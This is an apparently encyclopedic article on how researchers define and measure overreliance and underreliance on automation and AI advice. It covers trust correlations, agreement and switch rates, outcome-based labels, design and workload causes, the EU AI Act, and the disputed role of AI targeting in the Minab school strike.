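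The restatement also changed what is judged from a habit to a single decision. Imagine a loan officer who accepts all 100 recommendations from a program, 90 of which are correct. In the 1997 sense, this is misuse if the officer should not have handed the whole job to a program that good. That depends on how well the officer does unaided and how much harm mistakes do. By the case-by-case definition, the officer relied appropriately 90 times and overrelied 10 times, despite doing the same thing each time. An officer who follows a program only once, and gets a wrong answer, has also overrelied by this definition, though few people would say that officer relies on machines too much. Researchers dispute whether accepting a wrong answer should be enough to count as overreliance.

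Overreliance now refers to single cases. Ibrahim and colleagues use a separate term, overdependence, for the habit of substituting a system for one's own judgment, learning and autonomy. They write that the two can reinforce each other but can also arise independently. For example, a student who has a chatbot outline every essay might catch every error it makes but never learn to write an outline.

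In the same paper, Ibrahim and colleagues used a different definition when they needed to count cases of overreliance. To track it over a decade, they had three language models label 1,339 AI incident reports according to whether people had relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Unlike the definition based on incorrect outputs, this criterion depends on how carefully people acted rather than whether the system was right.

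### Over-trust without overreliance, and overreliance without over-trust

Over-trust and overreliance are different things, because cases exist, or are easy to imagine, in which a person has both, neither, or only one of them.

Over-trust and overreliance occurred together when lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the lawyers did not know the cases were fake. The lawyers apparently over-trusted the model, believing it could do something it could not, and over-relied on it by acting on that belief.

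A translator might over-trust a program without overrelying on it. Suppose she wrongly believes it never makes mistakes, but her client's contract forbids machine translation, so she translates every sentence herself. A questionnaire would reveal her over-trust, but someone watching her work would not see her rely on the program. If the client dropped the rule, she might start using the program and miss its mistakes.

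The best evidence of overreliance without over-trust comes from students. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each as the students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students were skeptical of the AI, mentioning invented facts and weak mathematics, but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and would not judge them. One, who knew that AI makes mistakes, admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should". The students trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent.

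A study of eight volunteers cannot show how common this is, and the researchers relied on students' accounts of their habits rather than records of use. The student also admitted to using AI too much, which is different from accepting wrong answers from it. Still, the remark fits badly with two of the three points on which definitions supposedly agree. The student's expectations seem to match the system fairly well, and the overuse is at least partly deliberate. This student would therefore learn nothing new from a warning about the system's errors, which is the obvious remedy for over-trust. Pal and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead direct students to human help, for example by drafting questions for them to take to a teaching assistant.

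In the remaining combination, a person neither over-trusts the system nor overrelies on it, but may still judge it badly. This group includes a loan officer who knows that a risk score works well for salaried applicants and badly for the self-employed, and uses it accordingly. It also includes a mill operator who thinks a good controller is worthless and keeps it switched off.

### How well do trust ratings predict reliance?

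How much people say they trust a system is only weakly related to how much they depend on it, so researchers can't use trust questionnaires in place of observing behavior. Patton reviewed published studies that had measured both and found a weighted average correlation of 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 2 percent of the variation in one measure goes with variation in the other.

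The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, and an experiment of the same size by the same researchers gave −0.16, so neither result is strong evidence alone. Questionnaires are also imprecise, which weakens correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how consistent its results are. If both reliabilities were a mediocre 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.21, which is still a weak relationship and would account for only 4.6 percent of the variation.

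Patton found a stronger relationship between trust and monitoring. People who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The average leaves out a study in which people had to click to see extra information, and the remaining correlations come from two papers with 35 and 6 participants.

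Trust can affect dependence even when the correlation between them across people is low. If Ana gives a system a higher trust rating than Ben does, the low correlation means we can say little about which of them will depend on it more. They may differ in workload, in confidence in their own ability, or in how they use a rating scale. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, again found a low correlation across people, but when experimenters made automation more reliable, both trust and dependence rose. Trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, so a company that improves its product and sees trust rise sharply should not expect an equal change in how much customers depend on it.

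More recent work on AI advice supports this. Spillner and colleagues had 300 people judge whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 cases. Participants' reported trust in the AI correlated only weakly with their actual reliance on it. The experimenters asked some participants to give an initial answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Contrary to what one would hope, this increased overreliance, but it did not directly change how much people said they trusted the system.

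Trust ratings are better at predicting what people intend to do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for users of generative AI, reports that a three-item trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. People may not act on that intention if they lack time or permission. The review adds that a high or low trust score alone cannot show that someone has good judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), an analysis of 22 experiments, also separates trust from appropriate reliance, citing recent evidence that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A researcher can determine that only by knowing which advice was correct and what people did with it.

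Some studies avoid the question by measuring trust through behavior. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used the number of times people follow AI predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts differ. If a study uses the same count for both, its measures of trust and reliance will always agree, so their agreement is not evidence of how people's trust relates to their reliance.

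In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Andrea Ferrario (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for a closer connection between trust and reliance. Ferrario rejects the common view that trust is reliance plus something extra, such as a belief in the other party's goodwill. Instead, Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance that describes how efficient it is, so all reliance involves some trust, and a person who relies on a system while spending little effort on monitoring it has a high level of trust. This makes trust easier to observe and avoids attributing goodwill to software. But it doesn't distinguish between a student who believes everything a chatbot produces and one who doubts its answers but is too tired to check them. Both spend equally little effort on monitoring, but they need different help.

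### Two meanings of "misuse"

While automation researchers were shifting from the term "misuse" to "overreliance", people who work on AI policy and safety came to use "misuse" differently, usually to mean deliberately using AI to cause harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, lists misuse as one of four areas of risk, and its strategy against misuse is to keep "threat actors" from gaining access to dangerous capabilities.

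The two meanings of "misuse" hardly overlap. A nurse who follows a program's wrong dosage recommendation while trying to help a patient has misused the program in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing letters to pensioners, and checks each one before sending it, has misused the chatbot in the policy sense while relying on it as much as the task warrants. Blocking the fraudster's account is a sensible response, but blocking the nurse's would also remove the program's good recommendations.

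The older meaning is still in use. Raees and Papangelis write of the "misuse and disuse" of AI when discussing people who rely on it too much or too little, and Patton at one point applies "misuse" to both errors. When a document on AI warns of misuse, readers can usually tell which sense is meant from the person described. The word refers to malicious use if that person wants to do harm, and to what most researchers now call overreliance if the person wants a correct answer but is about to accept a wrong one.

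## What became of abuse, the failing of designers and managers?

Abuse, or automating work without due regard for human performance, has no counterpart in the newer terms, overreliance and underreliance. Anyone who sorts failures into those two categories therefore has to record a failure as the user's error, even if an alarm setting or a manager's deadline led to it.

The idea behind abuse is older than the term, and it survived in other fields. In her 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge objected to automating as much as possible because designers make mistakes too, and because taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. This account of her argument comes from a summary by Parker and Grote, reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work. The psychologist James Reason wrote in 1990 that operators tend to be "the inheritors of system defects"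 created by designers, installers and managers. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes him under the heading of design-induced error.

Researchers who study AI advice also know that design affects reliance, since they often vary the design to test its effect, but they still attribute the resulting errors to participants. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, asking people for an initial answer increased overreliance. The experimenters caused that increase but reported it as something participants did.

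### How a design or a rule becomes a user's error

Alarms are the oldest example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in its 2003 human-factors design standard that a system built to minimize misses above all else is likely to give frequent false alarms and so cause the cry-wolf effect. Suppose 98 of every 100 alarms are false and an operator ignores them all. Scored case by case, the operator was right 98 times and underrelied on the alarm twice. This scoring measures the operator's decisions but not the designer's choice of alarm threshold.

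Work quotas can have a similar effect by leaving people too little time to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it.

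By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers covered about 84 percent by the end, up from about 19 percent.

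People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but the number without human review grew ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unreviewed. If a reviewer with this workload approves a faulty change without comment, a case-by-case count records one instance of overreliance but not the workload. He et al. cite Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper when they warn that reliance drifts toward misuse when people cannot keep up with what they supervise.

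It is less clear that the company relied on AI too much. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but they add that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Perhaps the AI's code and the automated reviews were good enough that some of the human checking had been unnecessary.

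The quota's contribution is also uncertain. Output barely changed when the company announced the quota, but rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Because the quota applied to everyone from the same date, the researchers could not separate its direct effect from other changes at the company. The study is good evidence that the volume of work outgrew human review and that the company's measure of success did not show this, but weaker evidence that the quota was responsible.

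*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review is less common for AI-written changes in open-source AI projects. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so differences between contributors may explain it better than anything about AI-written code.

An interface can discourage checking even without a quota. An insurance clerk might be able to approve a program's recommendation with one click but have to fill in a six-minute form to reject it. Rejecting 20 recommendations a day would then take two hours. If a wrong approval costs the customer money but has no consequences for the clerk, the clerk has a reason to approve doubtful cases, however well they understand the program's weaknesses. Making rejection as easy as approval would help more than telling the clerk to be careful.

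### How law and design standards divide the duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively, including with suitable interface tools. Providers must also enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, and remain aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. The article calls this tendency automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

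The Act thus treats overreliance as partly the responsibility of those who build and deploy a system. But awareness of automation bias does little to help a loan officer who needs ten minutes to read a file and has two. A regulator could argue that effective oversight requires enough time, or that "support" includes it, but neither article mentions workload.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

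The FAA standard is more specific about working conditions. It allows designers to automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing the human's, which is close to a ban on abuse as Parasuraman and Riley defined it. Designers must also test automation with representative users in a realistic setting before introducing it, to make sure it does not increase workload or compromise performance.

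Other provisions are recommendations, which the standard marks with "should" instead of "shall". Designers should keep the task load low enough for people to monitor the automation, set alarms with the base rate in mind, and tell users that false alarms are inevitable. Nobody should have to do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a time. The FAA cites the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, among other work, for that limit, but the participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The experiments better support the recommendation about task load.

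Despite these demands on designers, the FAA holds that it is "ultimately the user who is responsible for the task", and gives this as a reason to keep the user in command. This is fair if the user has the time and information to take command. But if a designer ignores the recommendations on alarms and workload, the user is still responsible for a task that may no longer be feasible.

### The school in Minab

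The most serious recent dispute about who is to blame for overreliance concerns a military system, which the AI Act exempts. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System.

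In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended attacking it, and some personnel at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. By the same account, the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts.

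Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), an article about the same investigation, names overreliance in its headline. Yet most of the failures in Bloomberg's account happened before anyone at Central Command considered a recommendation. Planners set the pace of the strikes, and officials cut the civilian-harm staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems did not communicate with one another. If these accounts are right, the strike involved a good deal of what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

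Palantir rejects the blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter post hostile to the Trump administration, reports that Palantir denied being responsible for the data Maven used or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but it does not settle whether Maven's design encouraged people to trust it too much. Erfan writes that some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and that Palantir later added a feature to re-review intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The new feature suggests that such a check was feasible, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

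Others blamed human analysts. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the compound had probably come from a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images. This is compatible with Bloomberg's later account, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years before.

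The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to O'Connor, and important facts remain in dispute. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. If so, that person may still have overrelied on the system, because overreliance means giving a recommendation too much weight in one's own decision.

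Accounts of the warnings also differ. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, by contrast, personnel counted on a flag that never appeared. Both could be true if the warnings and the recommendations came from different software. But staff who dismissed a warning to save time made a different mistake from staff who were reassured because Maven showed no warning. To judge the first group, one would also need to know how many other targets carried the same warning. If most did, reviewers may have learned very little from it about this one.

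### Should abuse remain a category?

Abuse is worth keeping as a category mainly because it directs attention to the people who can change the conditions. A hospital that finds its nurses overrelying on a dosage program will probably send them on a course. If it asked whether it had automated the work badly, it might discover that the nurses have thirty seconds per prescription, which a course won't change. Buyers share the responsibility. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

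The argument against listing abuse alongside misuse and disuse is that those terms describe patterns of use, while abuse describes one possible cause of them. A researcher who sorted incidents into the three categories would have to put many of them in two, and the totals would mean little. Abuse is also harder to observe, because "due regard" concerns how carefully designers and managers thought about the people who would do the work. By that standard, a careless designer has committed abuse even if the product happens to suit its users, and a careful designer who makes an honest mistake has not.

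Excusing users by definition would also hinder research. If researchers classified accepting bad advice under an impossible deadline as abuse rather than overreliance, they could no longer test whether deadlines cause overreliance, because their definition would exclude the cases they needed to count.

These objections are good reasons to record abuse separately, but not to leave it out. An incident report could record what the user did in one place, and who set the alarm threshold, the deadline or the screen layout in another. Both entries can assign blame. One way to divide the blame is to ask whether other competent people in the same position would probably have done the same. On the Royal Majesty, the small display and the silent alarm help explain why the whole bridge crew missed the loss of the GPS signal, and the designers bear much of the responsibility for that, but these flaws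 do not explain why the second officer told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not.

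## Can overreliance be read off how often people follow advice?

A behavior standard measures reliance by how often or how far people follow advice. For example, a court that suspects its judges of relying too much on COMPAS could count how often their decisions match its estimates. The court already has the records, and judges could not change the count through their answers to a questionnaire. The court also would not have to find out who reoffended, because the standard needs no ground truth.

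A very high rate of following advice can be evidence of overreliance, but only if we also know how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a loan program is wrong in about 1 case in 20, and an officer whose job is to check it has accepted all of its last 2,000 recommendations. About a hundred of those were probably wrong, and although the bank can't say which ones, it has good reason to think the officer isn't catching them. Most people follow advice only some of the time, and their rates are harder to interpret.

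### Three ways to measure following

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the advice. It requires only the final decisions, so researchers can use it when the advice is on the screen from the start. Its weakness is that people also agree with advice by coincidence. On yes-or-no questions, if a person is right with probability *p*, a program is right with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated, they will match with probability:

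*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on predicting students' graduation, participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were right 67 percent of the time, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time. By the formula, their answers would have matched the AI's in 58 percent of cases even if they had never seen its prediction. The agreement rate across the whole experiment was 73 percent, so most of it could have been coincidence. Coincidental agreement also becomes more common as skill increases. A radiologist and a program that are each right 95 percent of the time will match in more than 90 percent of cases, even if the radiologist ignores the program.

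The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person changed to the advised answer, counting only cases where their first answer differed from the advice. In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition, they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They switched in 44 percent of those cases. Yet the paper's figures imply that their final answers matched the AI's in 91 percent of all cases, because about 85 percent of their first answers already did. The rate at which they followed the AI therefore depends on whether those initial matches are counted.

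A switch rate of 44 percent could also reflect good or bad judgment. The AI was right in about 64 percent of the disagreements, so participants who always switched to its answer would have been right that often. The actual participants were right in 68 percent, because they were fairly good at choosing when to switch. If they had switched just as often but at random, they would have been right in 48 percent.

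The third measure, weight of advice, is for numerical estimates. Eckhardt and colleagues give the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a stranger weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163", and settles on 152. The estimate has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can take extreme values when the two are close. A person who moves from 162 to 165 after the same advice scores 3, which researchers usually cut to 1.

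None of the three measures shows why people followed the advice, and people often have good reasons to follow it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The only unique predictor of how much weight people gave to advice was information suggesting how good the adviser was.

### Is 81 percent agreement too much?

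*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people follow a model more when told it is accurate. For each of 40 real speed dates, 1,994 online participants read about the date and predicted whether one of the daters would want to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and could revise their own. Some participants read that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on earlier data, and others received no figure. The researchers had built four models for which these figures were true, and all four made identical predictions on the 40 dates, so differences between the groups could not come from the quality of the advice.

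According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, participants agreed with the model 81 percent of the time when its stated accuracy was 95 percent, and 75 percent of the time when it was 60 percent. Stated accuracy had a stronger effect on the switch rate, as one would expect if coincidental agreement weakens the effect on the agreement rate.

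A 35-point difference in stated accuracy produced a 6-point difference in agreement. We can't tell from the agreement rates whether the 60 percent group relied too much or the 95 percent group relied too little, because the right rate of agreement is usually not equal to the model's accuracy. Someone who believes a model is right 95 percent of the time, and can't spot its mistakes, should follow it every time. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time should rarely defer to a model that is right 60 percent of the time, but will still agree with it in more than half of cases.

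Whether participants in the experiment relied too little on the model depends on whether we judge them by what they knew or by how the model performed. The model was right on 80 percent of the dates, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well on the first twenty. Nearly all the others would have scored higher by copying it, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But they didn't know this until halfway through, when Yin and colleagues showed them their own score and the model's. Before that, people who had read that the model was 60 percent accurate had a sensible reason to rely on it less.

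After the feedback, agreement with the model rose in all ten groups, including those who had expected 95 percent accuracy and learned that the model was only 80 percent accurate. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own.

### Following advice against one's own assessment

A researcher can also look for people who follow advice despite having reason to reject it. Buijsman reports that Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) did this with a game about money and found that merely knowing advice came from an AI made people overrely on it. People followed it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment.

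*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) describes a plan for a game in which one player receives some money and either keeps it or hands all of it to a partner. The amount handed over triples, and the partner then keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over $10 ends up with $15 or nothing, so handing it over makes money on average only if the chance of a return is above two-thirds. Players change partners every round. In one round, the player receives a recommendation based on the new partner's past decisions, labeled as coming from an expert or from an AI.

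Suppose the partner has returned money in only one of the last five rounds. Most players would keep their $10. If the AI recommends handing it over and the player follows the advice, the researchers treat that as a sign of overtrust. They compare each player's choices with the intuitions that player reported and with the choices of a control group that receives no advice.

This is better evidence than a bare rate because it shows what people set aside to follow the advice. But advice is only useful if people sometimes follow it against their intuitions. A driver gains nothing from a navigation program if she obeys it only when it picks the road she would have taken anyway. Schreck and colleagues answer that players receive advice only once, so they have no experience to suggest that it beats their own judgment. The adviser also has no inside information, since it works from the partner's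 history. These are good reasons to think that obedient players made a mistake, but they concern what the players had grounds to believe. A player might reply that a language model could see a pattern in the history that people miss, and we would have to assess that belief before calling the player's choice overreliance.

Klingbeil and colleagues also found that following the AI often led to inefficient outcomes for the player and undesirable effects on others. That strengthens their case, but the case then depends on results as well as behavior.

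### One aid, two verdicts

The soldier-detection studies by Dzindolet and colleagues show how hard it is to label people by how often they follow advice. The researchers inferred misuse when participants saw the aid's answer before deciding, because participants made more errors when the aid was wrong (0.27) than when it was right (0.13). They inferred disuse when participants saw the aid's answer after deciding, because 81 percent of those with a far better aid chose to be paid for their own answers rather than the aid's.

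Both groups looked at the same kind of photographs with the same kind of aid, a program that supposedly searched for contrasts that might indicate a person. It is unlikely that one study happened to recruit misusers and the other disusers. The difference between the groups suggests that "misuser" and "disuser" describe how people behave under particular conditions and aren't reliable descriptions of their character.

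The first result is also doubtful evidence of misuse. A participant might see clearly in 70 percent of the photographs and always judge those correctly, but have no idea about the rest. If her aid is right 90 percent of the time, and equally often on clear and unclear photographs, she does best by trusting her eyes when she sees clearly and following the aid when she doesn't. She will then be wrong on 30 percent of the photographs where the aid is wrong and on none where it is right. This gap in error rates is larger than the real participants', but she has made no avoidable mistake. Almost anyone who uses an imperfect aid will show such a gap.

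A better sign of misjudgment is that people relied on the aid to a similar extent whether it was accurate 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. A less accurate aid deserves less influence, so at least one group probably relied on its aid too much or too little, but the similarity doesn't show which group.

The second result has other explanations too. Participants could not use the aid's verdicts in their answers, so the studies did not measure whether they would follow its advice on a photograph. They chose only whether their pay would depend on their own record or the aid's. With ten trials at 50 cents each, someone whose aid was right 20 percentage points more often than they were would earn an average of one dollar less by choosing their own record. Some participants thought it was fair to be paid for their own work, and they may have made that choice even though they judged the aid accurately.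 One wrote that earnings should depend on "how well I did or didn't do". In one of the experiments, 17 percent of those with an automated aid gave a moral reason of this kind, as did 44 percent of those who believed their aid was another person.

Others had an even better reason for rejecting the aid. Among participants who learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71 percent correctly explained that they would not earn more by choosing it. It would be inaccurate to count their rejection of the aid as disuse.

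The studies therefore differed in the timing of the advice, the feedback, the pay and the kind of choice. Dzindolet and colleagues emphasize timing, but newer experiments don't support a simple rule that showing advice first leads to overreliance and showing it later leads to underreliance. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants accepted more wrong advice when they had to give their own answer first. Kokje and colleagues found that people who saw advice only when it contradicted their answer were less likely to follow it than people who saw it from the start. But the first group's rate covers only disagreements, while the second group's covers a mixture of easy and hard cases. Across all the photographs, the paper's figures imply that the first group matched the AI slightly more often, at 91 percent compared with 89 percent.

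### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about algorithms seem to conflict in the same way. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they see it outperform a human forecaster. People lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. This avoidance looks like disuse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm, which looks more like misuse.

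The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues point out that in the control conditions of the 2015 experiments, participants chose the algorithm more often than the human. Aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, although later writers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithms less than other people did, which hurt their accuracy.

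*Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), a National Law Review press release, describes a more recent meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu of MIT and co-authors explain both reactions by capability and personalization. People tend to favor AI if they think it more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to call for individual treatment, as in forecasting stock trends. Otherwise they tend to prefer a human, as for a diagnosis. If that is right, "averse" and "appreciative" are also poor descriptions of people, since the same person may favor AI for investing and be wary of it for medical care.

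### Could human advice provide the missing standard?

Logg and colleagues' method suggests a way to defend the behavior standard. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. Since the advice was identical, one might call the extra 15 percentage points overreliance on the algorithm, even without knowing the stranger's weight.

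This comparison assumes people give human advice the right weight, and they generally don't. According to Logg and colleagues, someone who receives advice from one randomly chosen person should usually average it with their own estimate, a weight of 0.5, but people typically give it 0.30 to 0.35. The advice in this experiment deserved much more weight because it was the average of 415 people's estimates. If *n* people's errors are unrelated and similar in size to one's own, the best weight for their average is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is already 0.91 for ten people. The stranger weighed 164 pounds. The algorithm group relied too much on the advice if the standard is how people treat human advice, but measured against the truth, both groups relied on it too little, and the algorithm group came closer to getting it right.

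People also treat a label as information about how accurate an aid is. Before starting, participants in Dzindolet and colleagues' study expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and a human aid to make about 46. Given those expectations, following the machine more would be reasonable. The expectations may have been wrong, but a researcher would have to compare them with the aids' actual accuracy to show that.

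Comparing the two labels can still show that people are inconsistent. If they know that an algorithm and a person are equally good advisers but follow the algorithm more, they must be giving at least one of them the wrong weight. They may be following the algorithm too much or the person too little, and we can't tell which without knowing how good the advice was.

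## Should overreliance be defined by whether the advice was correct?

The outcome standard judges reliance by whether the advice was correct in each case. Someone who follows wrong advice has overrelied, and someone who rejects correct advice has underrelied. Most research on AI advice uses some version of this definition. The soldier-detection studies came close to it by comparing people's errors on photographs where the aid was right with their errors on photographs where it was wrong.

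Suppose a loan officer sees a program's prediction that an applicant will repay, approves the loan, and later learns that the applicant defaulted. The officer overrelied by the outcome standard. The bank needs only the repayment record to judge this, not a theory about how often officers should agree with the program. But if the officer had read the file and decided to approve the loan before seeing the prediction, the prediction didn't change the decision, and researchers disagree about whether the officer relied on the program at all.

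### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

When people answer a question, see advice and then answer again, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis analyzed 22 experiments and found three views of what these combinations mean. Ten experiments used the traditional view, and ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The other two used the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed the same year.

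| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view (10 studies) | Appropriateness view (10 studies) | Dominance view (2 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
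| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

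The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final answer, so researchers can use them even when people see the advice before giving any answer. However, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) explains that the labels mix reliance with results that would have occurred without any advice. A loan officer who would have approved a bad loan anyway gets the same label as one who approved it because of the program's advice. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference important for ethics as well as measurement.

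The dominance view covers all eight combinations, but it calls any switch to the AI's answer "overreliance", so a person who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI shows "beneficial overreliance". Most other researchers would call that appropriate. The wording makes more sense given that Cabitza and colleagues wanted to measure how much power a technology has over people's decisions, for better or worse. Still, anyone comparing rates of overreliance across papers needs to check which combinations each paper counted. Raees and Papangelis use the word in two ways. In their table of the traditional view, they apply it whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong, but their formula for overreliance counts only people who started with the right answer.

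The table also works best for questions with two possible answers, where a wrong first answer and wrong advice must be the same. With three or more options, they can differ. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. A participant might first choose a cold for a patient with influenza, then switch to dengue after the program suggests it. The participant has followed wrong advice, but the appropriateness view does not count this as overreliance because the first answer was also wrong.

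### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios, one for each kind of case in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

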